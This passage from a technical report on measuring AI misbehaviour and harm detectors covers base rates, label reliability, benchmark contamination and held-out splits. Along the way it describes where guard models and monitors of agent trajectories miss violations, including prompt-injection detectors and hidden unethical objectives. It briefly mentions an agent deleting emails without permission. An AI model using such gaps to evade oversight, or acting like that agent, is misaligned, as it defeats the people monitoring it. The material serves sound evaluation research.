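| 0.9 | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
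| 0.999 | 98.9% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |

At low base rates, the useful differences between scores are in the third and fourth decimal places. A detector that rounds its scores to two decimals shows every score of 0.995 or higher as 1.00. At a base rate of 0.1%, a displayed score of 1.00 can therefore mean anything from a 17% chance of a violation to near certainty.

If the calibration data weren't balanced, the corrected odds must also be divided by the odds of a violation in those data. The correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated, and that violations and acceptable requests in real traffic resemble those in the calibration data, with only their proportions different. It doesn't change the order of the items, so it can't make a detector better at telling violations from acceptable requests, but it does affect where to put the threshold.

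### PreAct-Bench: precision at an 8% base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests of ethical-violation detectors that restates precision for a realistic base rate. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical action trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote both trajectories in each pair for the same task, but gave the unethical one a hidden objective. The detector receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether such a step will follow.

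In one example, a professor whose teaching assistants grade inconsistently drafts a marking guide, holds calibration sessions and sets up a final review of all grades. Each step is reasonable. In two steps hidden from the detector, the professor uses the final review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only 3 of 15 models predicted this.

The main results are F1 scores on balanced data. Human annotators, who agreed with each other only moderately, averaged 0.907. Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815, while the three Qwen3Guard models scored between 0.175 and 0.261. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in every domain, which is the F1 score a detector gets by flagging every item when half are violations.

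Gemma3-4B also averaged 0.667, and the paper's appendix confirms the explanation. In three of the five domains, the model missed nothing and its precision at an 8% base rate was 8.0%. When precision equals the base rate, a flag carries no information. For Qwen3-0.6B, however, the appendix contradicts the main results. It lists miss rates of 73% to 78%, and a detector that misses that much can't reach an F1 of 0.667 even with perfect precision, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same verdicts.

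The researchers recalculate precision because misbehaviour is much rarer in use than in a balanced benchmark. They use a base rate of 8%, taken from studies of how often users' chatbot queries are malicious. At that rate, 8 of every 100 queries would be malicious. A detector that classifies 90% of each kind correctly would flag about 7 malicious queries and 9 benign ones, so only 44% of its flags would be correct.

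The last column below converts the published precision to a base rate of 0.1%, using the likelihood ratio that each figure implies.

| Model | Average F1, balanced | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Implied precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% | unclear |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
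| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 44.5% | 82.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 52.3% | 87.8% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9.0% |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table and missed the fewest violations, but it also has the lowest precision. At an 8% base rate, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on F1 and had no false positives. The table's figures for Qwen3-8B-Thinking may not cover all five domains, because they are identical to the appendix's figures for politics alone. Its miss rates in the five domains average 49%.

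The researchers call a detector informative if it misses at most 25% of violations and has a precision of at least 70%. No model in the table meets both conditions, though a few do in single domains. In academia, for example, GPT-5.4 misses 22% of violations and has a precision of 100%.

A precision of 100% here means only that the test produced no false positives. Even if GPT-5.4 judged 1,000 ethical trajectories and flagged none, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. Its precision could then be as low as 95% at a base rate of 8%, and as low as 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

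The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the rate of malicious user queries isn't the rate at which models misbehave, and that they use it only as the closest proxy. That rate is probably much too high for at least some agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories, so unless the monitor missed nearly everything, the base rate of what it looks for is hundreds of times lower than 8%. At a base rate of 0.01%, a detector with the likelihood ratio of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would have a precision of about 1%.

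### How to estimate a base rate

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample of real traffic, but the sample must be large if violations are rare. If 0.1% of requests are violations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 should contain about ten. If it contains exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value takes nearly 100,000 labels.

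The people who label the sample also produce false positives. If they mark one acceptable request in a thousand as a violation, they will estimate a true base rate of 0.1% at roughly 0.2%.

Labelling flagged and unflagged requests separately saves some work, since violations are much more common among the flagged ones, but missed violations are still hard to count. If evaluators label 3,000 unflagged requests and find no violations, the violation rate among unflagged requests could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. In the million-request example, that would mean up to about 990 missed violations, although the detector missed only 50.

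A cheaper method starts from the flag rate, the share of all requests that the detector flags. It is the sum of correct and false flags, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate} - FPR}{TPR - FPR}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the million-request example, the flag rate is 1.094%, so the estimate is (1.094% − 1%) / (95% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true base rate.

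The estimate depends on knowing the false-positive rate almost exactly. Here the flag rate exceeds it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and that difference is the formula's only evidence of violations.

| False-positive rate used in the formula | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% (the true value) | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a point either doubles the estimated base rate or makes it negative, which is impossible. Estimating the base rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 1.1 million labelled acceptable requests just to measure the false-positive rate well enough, more than ten times as many labels as a plain random sample requires. The formula also fails if the test requests differ from real traffic. For example, a false-positive rate measured on a hard benign set will usually be too high, which will push the estimate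 down, possibly below zero.

The correction is more useful when violations are common and the detector's main error is missing them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies it to a language-model judge that checks transaction agents for defects and catches only about 18% to 22% of them. If this judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share is between 29% and 56%, depending on the assumed false-positive rate. On one dataset, the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that such a result can't put any limit on the true rate unless people check the cases independently.

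The flag rate also limits how high the base rate can be, even when the false-positive rate is unknown. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by the detection rate. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If it caught at least half the violations it was meant to catch, those violations made up at most 0.1% of that traffic, and its false-positive rate there can't have been much more than 0.05%.

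### What providers publish about real traffic

Some of the clearest prevalence figures from a provider are about users in distress, who aren't necessarily breaking any policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates in two units.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
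| Suicidal planning, ideation or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user for the week, even if the rest are ordinary. In the row on suicide, the user figure also has a narrower definition, covering only explicit indicators, while the message figure includes implicit ones.

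The base rate and the error rates have to use the same unit. For a detector that judges single messages, the base rate for psychosis or mania is 0.01%, and the detector in the million-request example would have a precision of 0.9%. Using the per-user figure of 0.07% would give 6.2%, about seven times too high. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measuring such rare events can have a large effect on the result. It also accepts some false positives in order to find enough of the real cases.

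Other published numbers are counts of flags or penalties. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a search of past conversations for harmful biological content. Anthropic ran a language model over about 133 million exchanges by contractors, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A transcript can contain many exchanges, so dividing 1,197 by 133 million doesn't give a flag rate. Estimating the base rate would also require knowing what share of harmful transcripts the model would have caught. About 95% of the flags came from staff or testers, which shows how much what a flag means can depend on who triggered it.

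Counts of banned accounts are even less informative about prevalence. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The nearly eightfold increase could reflect more violations, more users or better detection. The figures also count accounts rather than requests, and some bans are for breaches unrelated to harmful content, such as using the service from an unsupported region.

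The evidence is too limited to justify a single precision figure. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends stating the assumed base rate, reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separating kinds of request whose base rates differ. For the detector in the million-request example, precision rises from 0.9% to 49% as the base rate rises from 0.01% to 1%.

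## Who decides what counts as a violation, and how reliable are the labels?

Every detection rate measures agreement with someone's labels. Somebody writes a policy, and a person or a language model decides whether each test item breaks it. A detector reported to miss 10% of violations disagreed with the labeller about 10% of the items labelled as violations. The detector may be wrong, the labeller may be wrong, or the two may be following different policies.

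The word "ethical" doesn't specify which policy a violation breaks. Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, define ethics as a set of criteria derived from one chosen principle, and list 17 principles to choose from, including privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. They also describe as an open problem the lack of a test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is correct. In a detector evaluation, the labels have to serve as the oracle.

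### Three kinds of label

The oldest kind of label is a moral judgement. One part of the ETHICS dataset (Hendrycks et al., 2021) consists of short descriptions of actions, each labelled moral or immoral. The label applies to what the person in the description did and doesn't depend on any company's policy.

Most tests of guard models use harm categories from a provider's or researcher's policy. In the BeaverTails dataset, a prompt and its answer count as a violation if they fit any of 14 categories. A detector's score then depends on how well its own list of harms matches the dataset's. For example, ShieldGemma misses most of the violations in BeaverTails, but its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of those misses may be correct under that policy.

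The third kind of label applies the rules of one organisation. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that allows general wellness advice but forbids diagnosis. A detector trained to block all medical advice would produce false positives there. The paper's detector, also called CourtGuard, looks up the relevant policy text before it classifies an item. When the researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, it classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. One edit it labelled as vandalism was a redundant sentence about chess pawns, which no list of chatbot harms would cover.

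An action can violate one kind of rule and not another. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. Such a deletion breaks rules for agents, but may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content or cyberattacks.

### Why Safety-Flag left out the ETHICS items

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven datasets, including ETHICS and BeaverTails, into one test of about 1,400 items, in which models either flag each item or don't. Hu scored general-purpose models on all seven datasets but left ETHICS out when scoring guard models, because its items fall outside what those models are meant to detect. Someone who writes that they broke a promise to a friend may be describing something immoral, but the text breaks no content-safety policy. A guard model that labels the text "safe" is right under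 its own policy, so counting that as a miss would lower its detection rate without revealing a fault.

Unreliable labels weren't the reason. Hu had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, without seeing the existing labels. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

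$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Half the items were violations, so $p_e$ is about 0.5, and a kappa of 0.89 means that about 95% of the labels matched.

| Dataset | Items | GPT-5.5 and the labels | Claude and the labels | The two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 25 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Aegis | 25 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
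| All six | 150 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The ETHICS labels did well, so a label can be reliable and still be the wrong one for a particular detector.

### What agreement between models proves

High agreement shows that a reader who has only the policy and the item can usually reproduce the label. It is evidence that Hu didn't distort the labels of these six datasets when converting them to a single scheme. It doesn't show that the policy is sensible or that the labels are true. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake. They may also have seen these public datasets, with their labels, during training.

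With 25 items, the kappas in the Aegis row fit only one pattern, in which GPT-5.5 rejected four labels and Claude rejected the same four and one more, all in the same direction. On ETHICS, each model rejected one label, and not the same one, which looks like occasional slips. The shared disagreements on Aegis could mean that the labels are wrong, or that both models read the policy differently from the people or systems that produced the labels. Someone would have to read the five items against the policy to find out, because more model judges wouldn't settle it.

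Mo and colleagues rely on agreement between models on a larger scale. They relabelled 32,460 items from nine datasets with three models from different companies, and accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the item was unsafe and which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 items (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). Many of those disputes may have been only about categories, so the models disagreed about safety itself on at most 38% of items. The procedure directs human effort to the disputed items, but if all three models make the same mistake, the wrong label enters the benchmark unless a later spot check catches it.

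### How much do people agree?

In *PreAct-Bench*, where the task is to predict an unethical act from the innocent-looking steps before it, human annotators agreed only moderately. They rated each trajectory from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts averaged 0.464 across the five domains, from 0.359 in cybersecurity to 0.540 in academia. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. If annotators called about half the trajectories unethical, 0.464 means that two of them gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. On the original ratings, alpha was almost the same (0.469). The researchers attribute the moderate agreement partly to real ethical ambiguity, which a yes-or-no label hides.

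The benchmark's labels record whether GPT-5-mini wrote the trajectory with a hidden unethical objective, not how these annotators judged it. Agreement between the annotators and the labels was higher, at 0.624. This is some evidence for the labels, because it is what we would expect if the labels are right and people make separate mistakes.

The human score of 0.907 warrants more caution because the researchers removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, calculated against the same labels as the final score. Removing the lowest scorers can only raise the average. For example, if eight annotators score 0.9 and two score 0.2, removing those two raises the average from 0.76 to 0.9.

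The rule also favors annotators who flag too much over those who flag too little. On balanced data, an annotator who flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667 and is kept, while one who flags nothing gets 0 and is removed, even though it is reasonable to judge a series of proper-looking steps as proper. Some of the removed annotators were probably careless, but others may have been reluctant to accuse.

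The agreement figures give a rough check on the size of the effect. If annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, an alpha of 0.464 between them implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and their agreement of 0.624 with the labels implies about 81%. Both are well below the accuracy you would expect from an F1 of 0.907, perhaps because the agreement figures include annotators the researchers later removed. The 0.907 is best read as the score of annotators who turned out to be good at the task.

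People also disagree about ordinary harmful prompts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human labels with the original ones for prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset often used to train and test guard models. The two sets matched on 72.5% of prompts. The annotators changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A detector that agreed with these annotators every time would therefore be only 72.5% accurate against the original labels.

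### When a detector's developers correct the labels

When a detector disagrees with a benchmark's label, its developers sometimes argue that the label is wrong. In CourtGuard, one language model produces arguments that an answer breaks the policy, another produces arguments in its defence, and a third gives the verdict. Suleymanov and colleagues report several cases in which CourtGuard flagged an answer that a benchmark had labelled safe, and they side with CourtGuard. One answer recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. In another, a model agreed to write fake news intended to cause panic.

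Both look like real violations of the cited policy, a safety standard from the industry group MLCommons. But the original labellers may have used a different definition, in which case the labels are wrong only under the new policy. A few examples also can't show how common such errors are, or how often CourtGuard was wrong when it disagreed with a label.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by contrast, claims that 77% of its detector's apparent misses were acceptable items that the benchmarks had labelled harmful, such as obvious hyperbole, and it reports "de-noised" scores with those labels corrected. So one team finds benchmarks too lenient and the other too strict, and each finding favours the team's own detector. They could both be right, since they discuss different items and the WildGuardMix labels seem to contain errors in both directions. But developers who check the labels only where their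 detector was marked wrong will miss the label errors that raised its score.

Suppose a detector is right about 900 of 1,000 items and the labels are also right about 900, with independent errors. They disagree on 180 items, half of them because the label is wrong, so the detector scores 82% against the labels. If a reviewer checks the disagreements and corrects those 90 labels, the score rises to 91%. The detector's true accuracy is 90%, but the 10 items that both it and the labels get wrong are counted as correct because nobody checks them. The bias is small here, but it grows if the detector has learned the labels' mistakes or if the reviewer tends to side with the detector.

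A good check of the labels needs reviewers who see neither the detector's verdict nor the original label, and a comparison group of items on which the verdict and label agree. Land and Bikel (2026) include such a comparison in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which uses a statistical method from educational testing to find suspicious labels in language-model benchmarks. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Without the second figure, a reader couldn't tell whether the method finds bad labels or whether reviewers object to most labels they look at.

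Reading the detector's argument first can also affect a reviewer's judgment. In a separate test on privacy and copyright cases, Suleymanov and colleagues asked a legal expert to review CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, and the expert agreed in 31 of 33 cases (93.9%). An expert who had judged the cases before reading that reasoning might have agreed less often.

### What label errors do to a score

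If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a perfect detector disagrees with exactly those labels, so its measured accuracy is 1 − *e*. For a detector with true accuracy *a* whose errors are independent of the labeller's,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The second term counts the items on which the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect detector scores about 95%.

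A score of 1.0 against noisy labels is suspicious. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 labels in a test are right is about 1 in 28,000. Either the labels are much more accurate than that, or the detector has learned to repeat the labeller's errors. It can learn these errors when the same people or model labelled both the training and test data, or when the errors follow a pattern, such as marking every mention of a weapon as a violation.

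Label errors do far more damage when violations are rare. If 1,000 out of a million requests are violations, and a labeller mislabels 1% of the violations and 1% of the acceptable requests, the labeller will correctly mark 990 violations but also mark 9,990 acceptable requests as violations. About 91% of the requests marked as violations would then be acceptable.

| | Labelled violation | Labelled acceptable | Total |
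|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

A perfect detector would flag only the 1,000 true violations. These include 990 of the 10,980 labelled violations, so its measured detection rate would be 9%. A detector that copied every label, including the mistakes, would score 100% on every measure, even though 91% of its flags would be wrong.

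The labeller is in effect another detector, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A perfect detector's measured detection rate equals the labeller's precision, so it falls as violations become rarer, from 99% when half the requests are violations to 50% when 1% are and 9% when 0.1% are.

Correcting this takes fairly little extra labelling, because almost all the error comes from acceptable requests labelled as violations. If a second labeller with the same error rates and independent mistakes checks only the 10,980 labelled violations, about 980 true violations and 100 acceptable requests keep that label. The perfect detector's measured detection rate then rises to 91%.

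### What to do with contested items

Using several annotators helps when labeling errors are occasional mistakes. If three annotators are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a perfect detector's expected measured accuracy rises from 90% to 97.2%. Voting doesn't help when the policy itself is unclear, and it hides the disagreement by making a 2–1 split look as certain as a unanimous vote.

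Another option is to put ambiguous items in their own class. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes training data in which items with split votes, about 5.5% of the total, get the label "Borderline". Evaluators can also drop the uncertain items, as Hu did with statements from the ToxiGen dataset whose human toxicity rating was 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases detectors are most likely to get wrong.

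The choice of how to treat contested items can change a score more than improving the detector would. For example, a test might contain 400 clear violations, 400 clearly acceptable requests and 200 contested items. The detector flags 380 of the clear violations, 20 of the clearly acceptable requests and 120 of the contested items. A majority vote would label 100 of the contested items as violations, and the detector flags 70 of those 100.

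| Treatment of the contested items | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Follow the majority vote | 90.0% | 14.0% |
| Count them all as violations | 83.3% | 5.0% |
| Count them all as acceptable | 95.0% | 23.3% |

The detector's verdicts are the same in every row. The evaluator can avoid choosing between the rows by reporting the contested items separately. The detector then has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate on the clear items, and it flagged 60% of the contested ones. A company can learn from the 60% figure how the detector will treat requests on which its own reviewers would disagree, but the figure is neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

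## What makes a test set properly held out?

A held-out test set contains only items that developers did not use to train the detector, write its prompt or choose its threshold. If they used test items for any of these, the detector's score will be too high, even if every label is correct. Developers usually get a held-out set by dividing their labelled data into three parts.

| Data | What developers use it for |
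|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the detector, or supplying examples for its prompt |
| Validation | Comparing versions, revising the prompt and choosing the threshold |
| Test | Measuring the final version |

Test data become validation data as soon as someone changes the detector in response to its test results. If a developer reads ten missed violations, rewords the detector's prompt and reruns the test on the same data, the second score no longer comes from a held-out set.

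### The same or reworded items in training and test

The simplest leak is a test item that is also in the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish safety classifier built at the company Billennium. They found that 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a public Polish benchmark, were also in their training data. They dropped the benchmark from their evaluation and reported the overlap. Anyone who has the training data can easily check for exact copies.

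A search for exact copies misses rewordings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data based on the original questions can remain after developers delete the questions themselves. A search for near-duplicates, such as pairs of items that share most of their words, catches some of this material.

Removing duplicates from a test set may barely change a detector's score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined PIGuard, which detects prompt injections (instructions planted in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads). PIGuard's training data include 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a public benchmark of emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its planted instructions into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's training data. With a threshold that flagged 1%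 of benign items, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections across both halves and 95.1% in the test half alone.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. The unseen half of BIPIA was new to PIGuard only in its exact wording, because the same generator had produced the attacks in both halves and inserted them into the same kinds of document.

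A detector can also gain nothing from having seen the exact wording in training. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 instructions in another collection, but as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 in simulated customer-service records, and PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records whose instruction was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Only nine instructions were new to PIGuard, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the other 53 helped. Deleting shared items is therefore not enough to make a test independent, because a detector can also learn the form in which a source presents its items.

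### Public benchmarks in a model's training data

Evaluators usually can't search the training data of a general-purpose model used as a detector, but they can check whether the model recites the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four base models (language models that haven't yet had chat training) this way. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the items in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%. After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next ones in order.

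Those figures are minimums, since a model can memorize an answer without reproducing the whole item. HumanEval tests coding, not ethics, but many safety benchmarks are just as public, and their labels are usually in the same file as the prompts.

One remedy is to use test items created after the model's training data ends. Liu tested Llama 3.1 8B as a detector partly because its training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so memorising the benchmark can't explain its 55.3% detection rate there. Private items also work, unless the company that runs the model trains on what testers send it.

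### Items from one source on both sides of a split

A random split separates items that belong in the same set. Suppose a developer writes ten variants of each of many templates and randomly puts 80% of the items into training. All ten variants of a template end up in the same set with probability $0.8^{10} + 0.2^{10}$, or about 11%. The other 89% of templates appear in both training and test. The chance that a given test item has no other variant of its template in the training data is about one in two million ($0.2^9$).

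*When Benchmarks Lie* measured the effect of holding out whole datasets, using 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations. It reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test sets both included items from every dataset, but 0.912 when the probe was tested on a dataset excluded from training. The probe therefore ranked a benign prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often.

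Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one dataset and by 25.4 points on another, from 94.5% to 69.1%, although the two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it. Accuracy fell partly because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. This was easy to do, as a second classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both classes.

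The remedy is a grouped split, which puts related items all in the training set or all in the test set. The right grouping depends on what will be new when the detector is in use.

| Split by | What stays together | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Everything from one dataset, website or company | Performance on text from a new source |
| Author or template | Everything one person wrote, or every variant of one template | Performance on people who phrase things differently |
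| Date | Everything before a cut-off date, for training | Performance on later items |

Grouping examples by too small a unit before splitting them lets information leak between the training and test sets. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found this in pathology benchmarks, which use images of tissue. The training and test sets overlapped more by the institution that supplied the tissue than by individual case, even where removing shared cases seemed to have worked. A detector's evaluation would have the same problem if each conversation appeared in only one set but conversations by the same hired writer appeared in both.

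Grouped splits also show how little independent evidence there is. *When Benchmarks Lie* has 105,000 prompts, but they provide only 17 test cases of how well a detector works on a new source, after two similar datasets were merged.

### Adjusting the prompt or threshold on the test items

A test score can be inflated without any training. Suppose a developer tries 20 wordings of a detector's prompt on 100 test items and reports the best score. If every wording has a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves each score about four points up or down. The best of the 20 will score about 87% if their errors are independent. With 1,000 test items, it would score about 82%. In practice, different wordings tend to fail on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller.

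In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) used two language models to find statements related to ethics principles in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. These statements aren't violations, but the measurement problem is the same. The researchers refined their prompt on 93 files and tested it on a separate set of 962. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on the first set and from 0.73 to 0.85 on the second.

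Reporting only the 0.92 would have overstated the detector's performance, but the improvement was real, since it was about as large on the held-out files. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.07, because the detector already scored lower on the held-out files before anyone changed the prompt.

Choosing a threshold on the test items has a similar effect. Górski and colleagues compared their classifier with Sójka, another Polish system, on the Gadzi Język benchmark. Their system seemed to lead on F1 averaged over five categories of harm, but only their thresholds had been tuned. Once they tuned both systems on the same data, their system no longer led.

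The same benchmark had influenced the classifier in other ways. The developers had noticed that its prompts were phrased as commands and generated training prompts in that style, though none of its 520 items was in the training data word for word. They disclose that they also chose their best model by its score on the benchmark. Each system led on two of the four public benchmarks that hadn't guided the choice of either system.

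Validation data must also include enough acceptable items. About 97% of Gadzi Język consists of requests related to crime, and thresholds that Górski and colleagues fitted on it flagged every safe input as crime.

Setting a separate threshold for each test dataset also inflates scores, because in real use there is no way to tell which dataset a request resembles. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) instead applies one threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks. It sets the threshold using predictions on items left out of training, keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. The reported scores come from those same predictions, but fitting a single threshold to 12,111 items is unlikely to inflate them much by chance.

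Liu chose each detector's threshold on the same benign items used for scoring, and says that this favours the detectors. Luck also affects results more when the test set is small. The main AgentDojo test has 585 benign items, so a false-positive rate of 1% depends on about six of them.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for its combined detector on 50 items written by a language model, but the researchers had used results on those items to make design decisions. They disclose this and also tested on 200 prompts from a separate public benchmark, half of them harmful. One component had an F1 of 0.87 on the 50 items but 0.667 on the 200 prompts, the same F1 as flagging every prompt.

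### Nine guard models on newly written prompts

The simplest way to test for all these leaks is to write new items. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compared guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 prompts written for the study. It gives both figures for nine of its ten models.

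The raw accuracies aren't directly comparable because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are acceptable, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A detector that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% accurate on the new ones, even if it had memorised none of them.

The last two columns below, calculated from the accuracies and each model's overall detection rate, remove most of this effect. Their values are ranges because a model may have passed anywhere from none to all of the ten acceptable new prompts.

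| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Fall in points | Implied detection rate, public | Implied detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
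| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by half, but its detection rate hardly changed. It missed nearly four-fifths of violations in both sets, which was harder to see in the public set because many acceptable prompts raised its accuracy. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from about nine in ten violations in the public set to about a third in the new one. The detection rates of the other models in the last five rows also fell, by roughly 18 points or more.

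The new set is large enough to establish falls of that size, since the margin of error for 145 prompts is about 8 points either way. It is too small to rank the models, because the three highest accuracies on new prompts (51.0%, 49.7% and 46.9%) differ by less than that margin. It also has too few acceptable prompts to measure false positives, because a model that allowed all ten could still have a false-positive rate of up to 26%.

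The cause of the drops is harder to establish. The new prompts were deliberately less explicit than most of the public ones. They were also created for the study, which may have biased them towards styles expected to get past the detectors. Even a model that had never seen the public benchmarks might therefore do worse on the new prompts. The study acknowledges that it can't prove contamination. A better test of memory would use new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty.

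### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A detector can also learn a shortcut that is present in both its training and test data. Guard models that judge a chatbot's answers learn from many refusals, and nearly all refusals are safe. But an answer that contains both a refusal and the harmful information is still a violation. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models recognise such answers.

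WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". A model trained on these data can learn that refusal wording means safety, because no example contradicts it.

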